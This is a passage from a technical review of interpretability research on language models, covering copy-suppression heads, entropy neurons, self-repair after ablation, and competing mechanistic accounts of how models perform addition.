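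The evidence for the second step of the mechanism is also weaker than the evidence for the third. When the researchers recomputed the head's attention using only how strongly the residual stream predicted each token, they recovered 25% of the effect. Allowing for related word forms and fitting a scale and an offset for every token raised this to 61%. Something else in the query evidently matters, but they don't know what. They also can't say exactly when the head will act or how strongly.

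### Why training would favour a counterweight

Language models learn by reducing their loss, which at each token is −log of the probability they gave to the token that came next. In the invented example, head 10.7 lowers the loss by 0.42 if the next word is "war" or anything else except "love". If the next word is "love", it raises the loss by 1.08. The head therefore lowers the average loss if "love" is the next word less than about 28% of the time in such contexts.

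More generally, suppose the model gives a copied token probability q, the token is actually right with frequency p, and a head lowers its logit by δ. The expected change in loss is

pδ + log(1 − q + q e^−δ)

For small δ this is approximately (p − q)δ, which is negative whenever q is larger than p. Some suppression therefore lowers the expected loss whenever the model is overconfident about copying, even though it worsens the prediction each time the copied token is right.

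The benefit can be small and infrequent. Ablating the direct effect of head 10.7 raised GPT-2 small's average loss by about 0.01, from about 3.03. Half of the head's benefit came from 5% of its predictions, and it hurt nearly as many predictions as it helped. McDougall and colleagues also found that the head makes the model's output less certain and reduces overconfidence, while most other heads do the opposite.

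This shows why training might keep such a head, but not why one forms. McDougall and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: to reduce overconfidence in general, to correct naive copying by earlier heads, or to cancel a tendency to repeat the current token that arises when embedding and unembedding share a matrix. The last can't be the whole explanation, because they also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which don't share the matrix. They proposed checking whether suppression appears in training along with copying.

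In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) later studied this order in Pythia, an open family of models with saved checkpoints from throughout training. Early in training, these models do worse than chance on IOI. At step 2,000, the 160M model preferred the right name only 31.7% of the time, although its loss on ordinary text was falling. A set of heads was already copying the repeated name. The head that later suppresses this name most strongly was almost inactive, with less than 1% of its attention on the second mention, but that share rose to 85% over the next thousand steps.

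The researchers then put the fully trained weights of this one head into the early model. The logit difference rose from −0.753 to 0.849, about a third of the way to its final value. In the 410M and 1B models, the same transplant closed 68% and 41% of the gap. This fits the idea that suppression corrects naive copying, but the head differs from head 10.7 because it lowers the wrong name and helps with the measured answer. Dahiya and Blondin can't explain why copying comes first.

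*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a toy model in which a copy-suppressing head works in parallel with the copying head, so it can't respond to that head's output. Ablating the suppressing head left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss slightly. The head seems to adjust the model's confidence rather than correct a particular mistake.

### "Negative" on one dataset

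Head 10.7 looks like a defect on IOI, where it reliably lowers the right answer, but on other prompts the same behaviour can favour the true answer. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model preferred the false answer, here "Google", in 96% of cases. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 opposed it most, together accounting for about 70% of the push from attention heads towards the true answer. They lowered "Google" and hardly raised "Apple". *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) confirmed the pattern in GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B.

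These heads suppress copying, whether or not the copied statement is true. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) put true statements in the prompt to test whether the heads recall facts or detect falsehoods. Strengthening the heads then suppressed the true answer as well.

The third case involves repeated random tokens, on which Olsson and colleagues had described heads that find an earlier match, as induction heads do, but lower the score of the token that followed it. A later version of *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) compared this "anti-induction" with suppression on IOI across several model families. Heads that did one tended strongly to do the other, and head 10.7 was an extreme case of both. So the same mechanism had looked like a negative name mover, a fact-promoting head or an anti-induction head, depending on the prompts.

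"Negative" therefore describes a component's effect on one measured answer and is little guide to its role in the model. A search that keeps only components with a positive effect will miss such heads. Ablations can also mislead, because removing a name mover leaves head 10.7 with less to suppress, which is one source of self-repair.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

MLP neurons can also lower the logits of particular tokens. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compares each neuron's output weights with the unembedding direction of every token. Prediction neurons strongly raise the logits of a small set of tokens, while suppression neurons strongly lower the logits of a small set. Suppression neurons predominate towards the end of the model, after prediction neurons have built up a set of candidates. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) found the highest density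 of suppression neurons in the final layers of every model it studied. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that in looped models, which run a block of layers several times, these neurons tend to be in the last part, which runs only once.

Suppression neurons can make a prediction less confident by suppressing the top token, which spreads the probabilities out, or more confident by suppressing its rivals, which concentrates them. A model needs a different mechanism to lower confidence without singling out any token. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how entropy neurons, named after the measure of how spread out the probabilities are, do this.

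Entropy neurons have unusually large output weights but barely affect any logit directly, because they write almost entirely into about a dozen of the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream, which the unembedding matrix maps to almost nothing. But the final normalisation step divides the whole stream by its overall size before the model computes the logits. Writing into these dimensions increases that size, which shrinks all the logits together and leaves the order of the tokens unchanged. If the top token leads by 3 logits, it is about 20 times as probable as the runner-up. A divisor 20% larger reduces the lead to 2.5 and the ratio to about 12.

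Stolfo and colleagues tested this by ablating neurons while holding the divisor fixed. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference to the effect of ablating randomly chosen neurons, but it removed much of the effect of ablating entropy neurons. A method that only measures direct contributions to the logits would therefore miss entropy neurons. Stolfo and colleagues found these neurons in several model families, in models up to the size of Llama 2 7B. They also found token frequency neurons, which shift the output towards or away from each word's overall frequency.

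Entropy neurons hedge against the same kind of mistake as head 10.7. When GPT-2 small reads 100 tokens and then the same 100 again, its induction heads make it very confident the second time. Entropy neuron 11.2378 becomes more active and counteracts that confidence. Holding the neuron down to its first-pass average reduced the output's entropy by up to 70%. Disabling three induction heads lowered the neuron's activity close to its first-pass level, so it seems to respond to induction. On ordinary text, it slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

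*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) extends this work on entropy neurons to prompts that contradict what the model learned in training. In models of up to 8 billion parameters, ablating these neurons changed whether the answer came from the prompt or from the model's own knowledge. Rescaling all logits equally can't change which token ranks first, so entropy neurons may do more than the rescaling Stolfo and colleagues describe. The study doesn't explain why ablating them has this effect.

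### Suppression in larger models

Copy suppression heads also occur in larger models, but they seem to be weaker. McDougall and colleagues found them in Llama 2 7B and 13B, where each head had a much smaller effect than in GPT-2 small. They think larger models spread copy suppression over more heads. Some heads suppressed copying in ordinary text but not in repeated random sequences. On IOI, the Llama models' heads didn't divide clearly into positive and negative ones, so these models probably solve the task differently. Campregher and colleagues also found that in larger models, the heads opposing copied statements depend more on the subject matter.

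More recent work on suppression has mostly studied particular tasks. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) examines how Gemma 3 12B moves away from its original answer when a question is negated. Restoring one head's contribution from the answer tokens (head 31.13) to its value without the negation made the original answer about 14% more probable. In an example where the answer changed from "Red" to "Blue", the head lowered "Red" but raised words related to black, so other components must have promoted "Blue".

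The same components may both promote some answers and suppress others. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studied questions with several correct answers, where a model has to recall new answers without repeating those it has already given. Most attention heads contributed moderately to both recalling new answers and suppressing repeats. Inhibition also occurs between learned features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, features for familiar names inhibit a default tendency to decline to answer.

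Head 10.7 is the only one of these suppressing components for which researchers have measured how much of its effect on ordinary text their explanation covers. McDougall and colleagues say head 11.10 does the same thing as 10.7 to a lesser extent. Researchers understand well how entropy neurons affect the output, but know much less about what activates them outside repeated text. The Gemma result covers one head's effect under negation, and the Pythia heads have been studied mainly on IOI. Nobody has yet shown that suppression spread over many heads can be explained in as much detail as head 10.7.

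## Redundancy and compensation after damage

Models often do nearly as well after an ablation as before it. Researchers tend to call this redundancy, but the word covers three arrangements. In parallel redundancy, several components do the same job at once, like the three name movers in the IOI circuit. In backup, a component that normally does little makes up for some of the loss when another component is ablated. In released opposition, a later component that normally counteracts the ablated one does so less once that component's output is gone, so performance recovers without anything replacing the ablated component.

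Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure compensation as

self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect

A head's direct effect is what it adds to the logit, excluding how later components respond. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The invented numbers below illustrate what this measure detects. Researchers ablate component A, which always adds 2 to the answer's logit. Component B comes later in the model.

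| Arrangement | B before | B after | Logit before | Logit after | Drop | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel redundancy | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Released opposition | −1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Parallel redundancy scores zero, even though the model may still give the right answer, because B was already contributing to that answer before the ablation. Backup and released opposition get the same score, but only backup leaves the model with any support for the answer. To tell them apart, researchers need to check what B contributed before the ablation.

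### Backup heads in the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any similar heads. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated their path patching with the name movers still ablated, picked the eight heads that now had the largest direct effect, and called them backup name movers.

In the undamaged model, four of these eight heads already behave much like name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends more to the first mention of the repeated name, and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses. "Backup" therefore describes what the heads do in this experiment, and for the four that resemble name movers, backup is not clearly distinct from parallel redundancy.

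The backup heads are only part of the reason the drop is small. McDougall and colleagues ablated the same name movers and measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference changed. The two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, now had less to suppress and accounted for 39% of the total change.

When the name movers copy a name, the negative heads attend to it more and the backup heads attend to it less. Ablating the name movers removes this suppression, so the backup heads attend to the name and copy it. McDougall and colleagues removed only the part of the signal along Mary's unembedding direction, which determines how strongly the residual stream predicts "Mary", and most backup heads hardly reacted. Something else in the name movers' output must suppress these heads, but they did not identify it.

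### The Hydra effect in Chinchilla

The IOI work covers one narrow task in one small model. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for compensation in a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated whole attention layers and MLP blocks one at a time, replacing each one's output with its outputs from other prompts.

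McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than the loss of its direct effect alone would cause. They had reason to expect at least as much damage, since ablation may also break later layers that depend on the ablated one. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named the effect after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Many later MLP blocks also lowered the logit of the model's top answer less than they had before the ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the attention and MLP changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

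The balance between attention layers and MLP blocks depends on the depth of the ablated layer. After ablation of earlier layers, later attention layers did more of the compensating. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the response. But the Hydra metaphor fits this case poorly, because almost all of the response came from MLP blocks opposing the output less.

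*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) describes similar compensation between layers in TabPFN 2.5, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data rather than text. However, the model typically did not recover from damage to its early layers.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a large intervention, and factual prompts are a small part of the text models process, so Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text. They used up to a million tokens from The Pile, the Pythia models' training dataset, and tested GPT-2 models and Llama 7B as well as Pythia. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. Because most heads matter for only a few tokens, they focused on the 2% of tokens where a head's direct effect was largest.

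Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete, so ablating a head usually still hurt the model's performance slightly. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the damage, and the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single, simple explanation.

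Compensation occurred even when heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B were ablated. Attention and MLP blocks in this model run in parallel, so no later head or neuron could respond to the ablation, only the final normalisation.

### Repair by normalisation

The final normalisation, through which entropy neurons act, divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Let a be the stream's total push towards a token before the division, and h the part that comes from one head. The token's logit is a/S, and the head's direct effect is h/S. Ablating the head removes h, but it also changes S to a new value S′:

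change in logit = (a − h)/S′ − a/S

If S had stayed the same, the change would have been −h/S. The difference between the two is the repair:

repair = (a − h) × (1/S′ − 1/S)

Dividing this by h/S gives the share of the head's direct effect that normalisation restores:

share repaired = ((a − h)/h) × (S/S′ − 1)

If a head contributes 3 of 8 units and S = 10, the logit starts at 8/10, or 0.80, and removing the head should lower it to 5/10, or 0.50, a loss of 0.30. If the ablation also shrinks S to 9, the logit becomes 5/9, or 0.556, and the loss is only 0.244. The change in S therefore repairs (5/3) × (10/9 − 1), or about 19%, of the expected loss without any backup component.

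The formula also shows how repair can exceed the damage. If a head supplies only 1% of the total push, (a − h)/h is 99, so a ratio S/S′ of 1.02 repairs 198% of the loss and the logit goes up. When Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of a last-layer head in Pythia-160M with zeros, the right token's logit sometimes rose even though the head had been contributing positively to it. But normalisation never changes the ranking of the tokens, so it can't return an answer to first place after another token has overtaken it.

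S shrinks when the head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream. Rushing and Nanda suggest that this alignment is common when several components support the same token. They tested one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it mattered most. S shrank 91% of the time when they replaced the head's output with output from unrelated text, 99% of the time when they used an average, and every time when they used zeros.

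Across models, they estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. This figure is rough because it covers only the 2% of tokens where each head mattered most, and because they capped each token's share between 0 and 100% after finding that the uncapped averages were extreme. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

### Opposition that switches off

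Heads and neurons account for the rest of the compensation. Researchers best understand the part that occurs when components that had lowered the answer's score do so less after the damage. Copy suppression is one source of this effect, as in IOI. Copy suppression can also compensate for damage to itself, which keeps an answer's score down instead of up. When McDougall and colleagues ablated head 10.7, the tokens it would have suppressed remained strongly predicted, and head 11.10 often suppressed them instead.

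MLP neurons are another source of compensation. In Rushing and Nanda's example, one component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the earlier component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x.

After head 10.11 in Pythia-160M was ablated, some neurons in the last MLP block compensated for the loss. The neuron that compensated most on each token had usually been lowering the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards, even though the block as a whole raised that logit. In Llama 7B, the last MLP block has 11,008 neurons, and the one that compensated most made up for at least 10% of the direct effect of head 30.8 in more than 40% of the cases studied.

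The neurons that compensate for damage vary from prompt to prompt. In the Pythia test, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens. Picking the top neurons after the fact also exaggerates their role, because many others shift slightly in both directions and largely cancel out. Rushing and Nanda suspect that the changes in about 40% of the layer's neurons are together too large to ignore.

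### Newer models

An ordinary ablation compares a model with and without a component, so it can't show whether a later component switches on when the first one's signal disappears or responds gradually as that signal weakens. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore varied the signal in steps. They asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single fact.

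In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to values between their activity on a statement and their activity on its partner. They called the setting λ. It is 1 in the normal run, 0 at the midpoint, where the neurons favour neither verdict, and −1 at the partner's value. A later component's contribution to the right verdict then roughly followed a line:

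contribution = own + γλ

If γ is negative, the component's contribution rises as the signal weakens. For neuron 27.13033 in Qwen2.5 7B, on true statements, own is −1.78 and γ is −1.16. Its fitted contribution is −2.94 in the normal run, −1.78 at the midpoint and −0.62 at full reversal. The neuron opposes the right verdict throughout, but the rise of 1.16 logits from the normal run to the midpoint looks like a repair.

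Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units, mostly to see whether the linear relationship held. The slope was reliably different from zero in 68 of them, negative in 52 and positive in 16. They had chosen units whose weights write words for truth or falsehood, so these proportions are weak evidence about models in general. The fitted lines predicted two intermediate settings to within 9% of a unit's range in the median case. Curves predicted them more accurately, so the response is smooth but not exactly linear. The models showed the same pattern before instruction tuning, so it comes from pretraining.

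Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons tested. This is consistent with the earlier estimate of 30%, because deletion shrinks the residual stream, while swapping in another value doesn't necessarily do so.

Ahmad and colleagues also revisited IOI in GPT-2 small, weakening name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in steps. Seven of the ten later heads responded linearly, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Five of the seven are backup name movers. These heads evidently respond to the name movers' signal across its normal range, rather than only when it disappears.

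Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair in general is the release of existing opposition. For the backup heads, the slopes don't establish this. A negative slope fits a head that pushes against the answer and then eases off, but it fits equally well a helpful head that the name movers hold back, which is how McDougall and colleagues describe backup heads. Two other backup heads showed no measurable response. The slopes are also somewhat fragile. When the researchers refitted them without the normal run, two of the later heads no longer passed the test, and a head that the intervention couldn't have affected passed it.

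Components often oppose each other even in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers write into the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer partly cancels the previous layer's output. The average cosine similarity between the two outputs was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. In Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer reversed some directions almost completely but reinforced others.

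When Patrawala and colleagues scaled a layer's output up, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they scaled it down, the opposition weakened. When they removed the output, some layers wrote in its direction instead of against it. This looks like backup, though the researchers caution that it may be a separate mechanism. They compared directions in the residual stream rather than effects on an answer, so the results don't show how much of any prediction survives. GPT-2 lacks this pattern between neighbouring layers, so the pattern can't explain the backup heads in IOI.

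### Why training produces compensation

It is surprising that models compensate for ablated heads, since heads are never ablated in normal use. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns not to rely too much on any one of them. GPT-2 was trained with dropout. But DeepMind trained the 7B Chinchilla model without it, and that model still shows the Hydra effect. The Pythia models, also trained without dropout, show self-repair and a weaker form of copy suppression. Dropout is therefore not necessary for compensation. It might still make compensation stronger, but these model families differ in too many other ways to tell.

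McGrath and colleagues instead conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components, which would favor models that can work without them. Released opposition does not need this explanation, because a component that corrects overconfident copying already lowers the loss when the model is intact, and its weakening after an ablation is a side effect.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that backup heads exist because each layer reduces whatever error remains in the current prediction. In their account, an early head that moves the right name also adds a signal that the name has been moved. Without that signal, a later head with the same ability moves the name. They found that backup name movers do move names in other text, and that they start doing so in IOI when given the residual stream that the regular name movers normally read. They also found that adding the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2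 medium back into its own input made the head contribute less.

Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to benefit from self-repair. They also point out that a circuit with several dependent steps, like the one containing the S-inhibition heads, is hard for later layers to repeat.

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for parallel redundancy in a much simpler setting. Schiffman trained small two-layer transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 53, so that 50 + 10 gives 7. The models learn to treat the numbers as rotations around a circle. They can use 26 different rotations, called modes, which differ in the size of each step. A single mode is enough to solve the task.

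The argument depends on weight decay, a training penalty on the sum of the squared weights. If one mode of strength 1 separates the right answer from the others by the required margin, its penalty is 1² = 1. If n equally useful modes produce that margin together, each needs a strength of only 1/n, and the total penalty is n × (1/n)² = 1/n, which falls as n grows.

Real modes aren't equally useful. Let α_k be the strength of mode k, ψ_k the margin it provides per unit of strength, and δ the margin required. Weight decay then favours the solution to

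minimise Σ α_k² subject to Σ α_k ψ_k ≥ δ

which is α_k = δψ_k / Σ_j ψ_j². Every mode gets some weight, and the more useful ones get more. With two modes that provide 1 and 2 units of margin, and a required margin of 1, the best strengths are 0.2 and 0.4, at a cost of 0.20. Using only the better mode would cost 0.25.

The experiments fit this argument well. The models first memorised their training examples and began to solve new ones only around epoch 800, when the part of the activity that carried the computation had about 15 dimensions. When Schiffman left weight decay on until epoch 20,000, that part grew to about 50 dimensions, and the number of modes approached 26. When he switched weight decay off after the models had learned the task, the computation stayed compact. With weight decay on, the number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed about the same, but the number he had to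 remove to make the models fail grew sharply.

Nobody has shown that this argument explains backup heads in pretrained language models. Schiffman suggests only that it is "perhaps" why disrupting IOI in six such models takes more dimensions than performing it. The argument assumes that the model has almost no prediction error left, so that weight decay dominates training. Language models never reach that point on ordinary text. It also assumes that the weight-decay penalty on a mode grows with the square of the mode's strength. If a mode's strength were the product of two separate weights, the penalty for strength α would be at least 2α, and splitting the work among several modes would not reduce the total. Above all, the argument predicts modes that are all active at once, whereas a backup head contributes little until something else fails.

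### What a small drop after ablation means

A component can contribute to a model's output even if ablating it causes only a small drop in performance. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the name mover heads write the answer, but ablating all of them reduces the logit difference by only 5%.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two identical circuits, either of which is enough for the task. Ablating either one alone doesn't hurt performance, so both look unimportant. Once one is removed, though, the task requires the other, so a circuit's importance score depends on what else is intact. A search that removes components one by one will keep whichever circuit it tests last. That circuit can be perfectly faithful and still leave out half of what the model does. This is why Wang and colleagues also compared their circuit with the full model after ablating the same heads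 in both.

Measuring direct effects avoids compensation but doesn't show how much the model depends on a component. In the example from Rushing and Nanda, the component contributes x, but the model loses only 0.3x without it. A study that reports only one of these numbers can easily mislead.

Rushing and Nanda think self-repair does limited harm to circuit studies. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair won't hide them, although it may change which borderline components are included in the circuit. They recommend avoiding zeros as replacement values, and either holding the normalisation fixed or using path patching. Narrow tasks like IOI remain a risk because compensation there can be almost complete.

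The same ablation can be a stronger intervention on one head than on another. Ahmad and colleagues found that replacing a name mover's output with its average on the IOI prompts pushed head 9.6 outside the range between λ = −1 and λ = 1 for 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for head 9.9. The linear relationship holds only within that range. A difference between the two heads' ablation scores may therefore partly reflect how far the ablation moved each head from its normal activity.

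## Many partial rules instead of one algorithm

The name movers in the IOI circuit all support the same answer for much the same reason. In other circuits, each component responds to something different, and none could produce the answer alone. For example, one neuron may raise the score of every number between 150 and 180, and another may respond to even numbers. Researchers call such a partial rule a heuristic, which helps on some inputs and is useless or wrong on others. The model gets the answer right when enough of its heuristics support the correct answer.

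Addition is the best case for examining this idea because several groups have studied it with different methods, in some of the same models. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides most of this work into studies that find algorithms and studies that find heuristics.

### Neurons that follow simple rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models calculate with a general procedure or remember answers from training, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =" for all four basic operations. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLP blocks compute the answer. About 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were enough for the model to calculate correctly.

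The researchers recorded how active each of these neurons was for every pair of numbers. Neuron 24.12439, for instance, is active on "226 − 68 =" because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to only one of the two numbers and often pass on information that later layers use.

To classify a neuron, the researchers multiplied its activity on each pair of numbers by how strongly its output weights favour the right answer. They then compared the pairs with the highest values to the pairs a proposed rule would cover, such as all those with an even first number. If the overlap was above 0.6, they counted the neuron as following that rule. This classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. But the researchers wrote the list of rules themselves after looking at the neurons, and one neuron can match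 several rules. The result therefore shows that most of these neurons have a recognisable pattern, but not that the patterns are separate rules.

The ablation tests are stronger evidence. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on prompts covered by that rule fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. The drop is only partial because each prompt also falls under several other rules. In a second test, they switched off neurons from the rules that applied to each individual prompt. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of important neurons from rules that didn't apply.

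The account explains mistakes much less well. If the model fails when it has too few rules for a problem, wrong answers should involve fewer relevant neurons than right ones. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong ones involved more. The relevant neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer on problems the model got wrong, but the difference is too small to predict which problems those will be.

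### Rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues similarly traced parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, one for the sum's rough size and one for its last digit. On the first path, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. On the second, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "_6 + _9" feature, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Each path raises the scores of many numbers, and both raise the score of 95.

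Neither path carries a 1 from the ones to the tens. Once the model has the last digit, the possible answers are ten apart (75, 85, 95, 105), so the rough estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum, and here it is off by 3. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, including the carried 1. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as before.

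Interventions mostly confirmed that the paths are separate. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit but kept the rough size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, but adding 6 and 6 in the same way would have given 92, so the exact numbers are not a reliable guide.

The "_6 + _9" feature is also active in text with no written sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the publication year. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with "_9 + _9", the prediction changed to 1998. The entries in this lookup table are therefore general-purpose and not limited to prompts with a plus sign.

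Ameisen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why such entries appear. Before its threshold, a transcoder feature's activity is a sum of one term for each number, plus a constant:

f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c

It follows that f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4). If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive. The feature would then be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which sums to 5. Therefore no feature can recognise "the sum is 5" in a single step, and something like a lookup table has to come in between. This argument doesn't cover the neurons in Llama models, which multiply two such sums together.

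### Numbers on a helix

A very different picture comes from Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, nearly the same models as Nikankin and colleagues, but began with how the models represent numbers. They found that the residual stream at a number *a* is close to

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

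The brackets contain nine values, and the matrix C maps them into the residual stream. The first value grows steadily with *a*. Each pair of cosine and sine values places *a* at a position on a circle that repeats every T numbers, so the position on the T = 10 circle gives the last digit. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, and here several circles share one line.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, as on a clock face. On each circle, the angle of the sum is the sum of the two angles:

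| Circle | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | An odd number |
| T = 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | A multiple of 5 |
| T = 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | A number ending in 5 |
| T = 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

With only the largest circle, a little noise could make 94 and 95 hard to tell apart, because they are just 3.6° apart on it. On the smallest circle they are on opposite sides.

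The main evidence comes from patching, in which the researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number and then inserted the fitted helix for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's real activity. Inserting a fit that used the same number of dimensions, chosen to capture as much variation as possible, raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect. At the last position, where the model produces its answer, the activity in some layers fits a helix for the sum a + b.

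In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last position, MLP blocks 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer. This is the same split between attention and MLP blocks that Nikankin and colleagues found. The open question is how the middle blocks combine the two helices. Rotation would require products of the two inputs:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

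Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find this calculation in the model. They have good evidence for the step's inputs and outputs, but the rotation between them is a hypothesis, and they accept that it may be one of several methods working together. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and the helix did worse than the general-purpose dimensions for multiplication and integer division.

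### Periodic neurons that add up to a rotation

The closest thing to a reconciliation is *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which studies how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving around a circle of 12 months as the researchers expected. When they patched the relevant part of the residual stream from a month question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to output the sum. On month questions that the model got wrong, the same patch produced the correct sum 63% of the time, so many of these mistakes happen after the addition.

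The researchers then looked for neurons in layer 18 that write into this part of the residual stream, and found 28. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. When they were the only neurons left on in that layer's MLP block, accuracy was 86%.

Each neuron is active at regular intervals as the sum increases, for instance at every fifth or every tenth number. On its own, such a neuron looks like one of the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues describe. But neurons with the same period write to the same plane of the residual stream, each adding a vector with its own direction and length. These vectors add up to one that points to the correct position on the circle. For "four hours after 18:00", the combined vector of the period-5 neurons points to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. The model can therefore carry out a smooth rule through a group of partial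 ones.

Part of the missing multiplication also appears here. Each Llama neuron multiplies two signals. For months, weekdays and hours, one signal follows the first input and the other follows the second in about 17 of the 28 neurons, giving the kind of product the rotation formula needs. For ordinary addition, both signals in every neuron respond to both numbers, so it is less clear how the calculation works.

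Feucht and colleagues don't claim that this settles the dispute, and it covers only one layer of one model. They picked neurons that write into directions carrying the sum, which may favour tidy neurons. They probably also missed neurons with long periods, since the 28 they picked did worst when both numbers were large. Nikankin and colleagues needed about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, and some of the rules they found, such as those for a range of results, aren't periodic. Ameisen and colleagues also found important features in Haiku, such as one for numbers beginning with 95, that don't fit a description in terms of circles. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still treats a unified account of arithmetic as an open problem.

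### How a tool can cut up a smooth rule

The disagreement may come partly from the tools. In a joint review of attribution graphs published in August 2025 by researchers from five organisations, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Training rewards a transcoder for preserving information and using few features at a time, but not for keeping related values together. A single circle can therefore turn into many features that look unrelated, and attribution graphs for addition do show lookup features where Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix.

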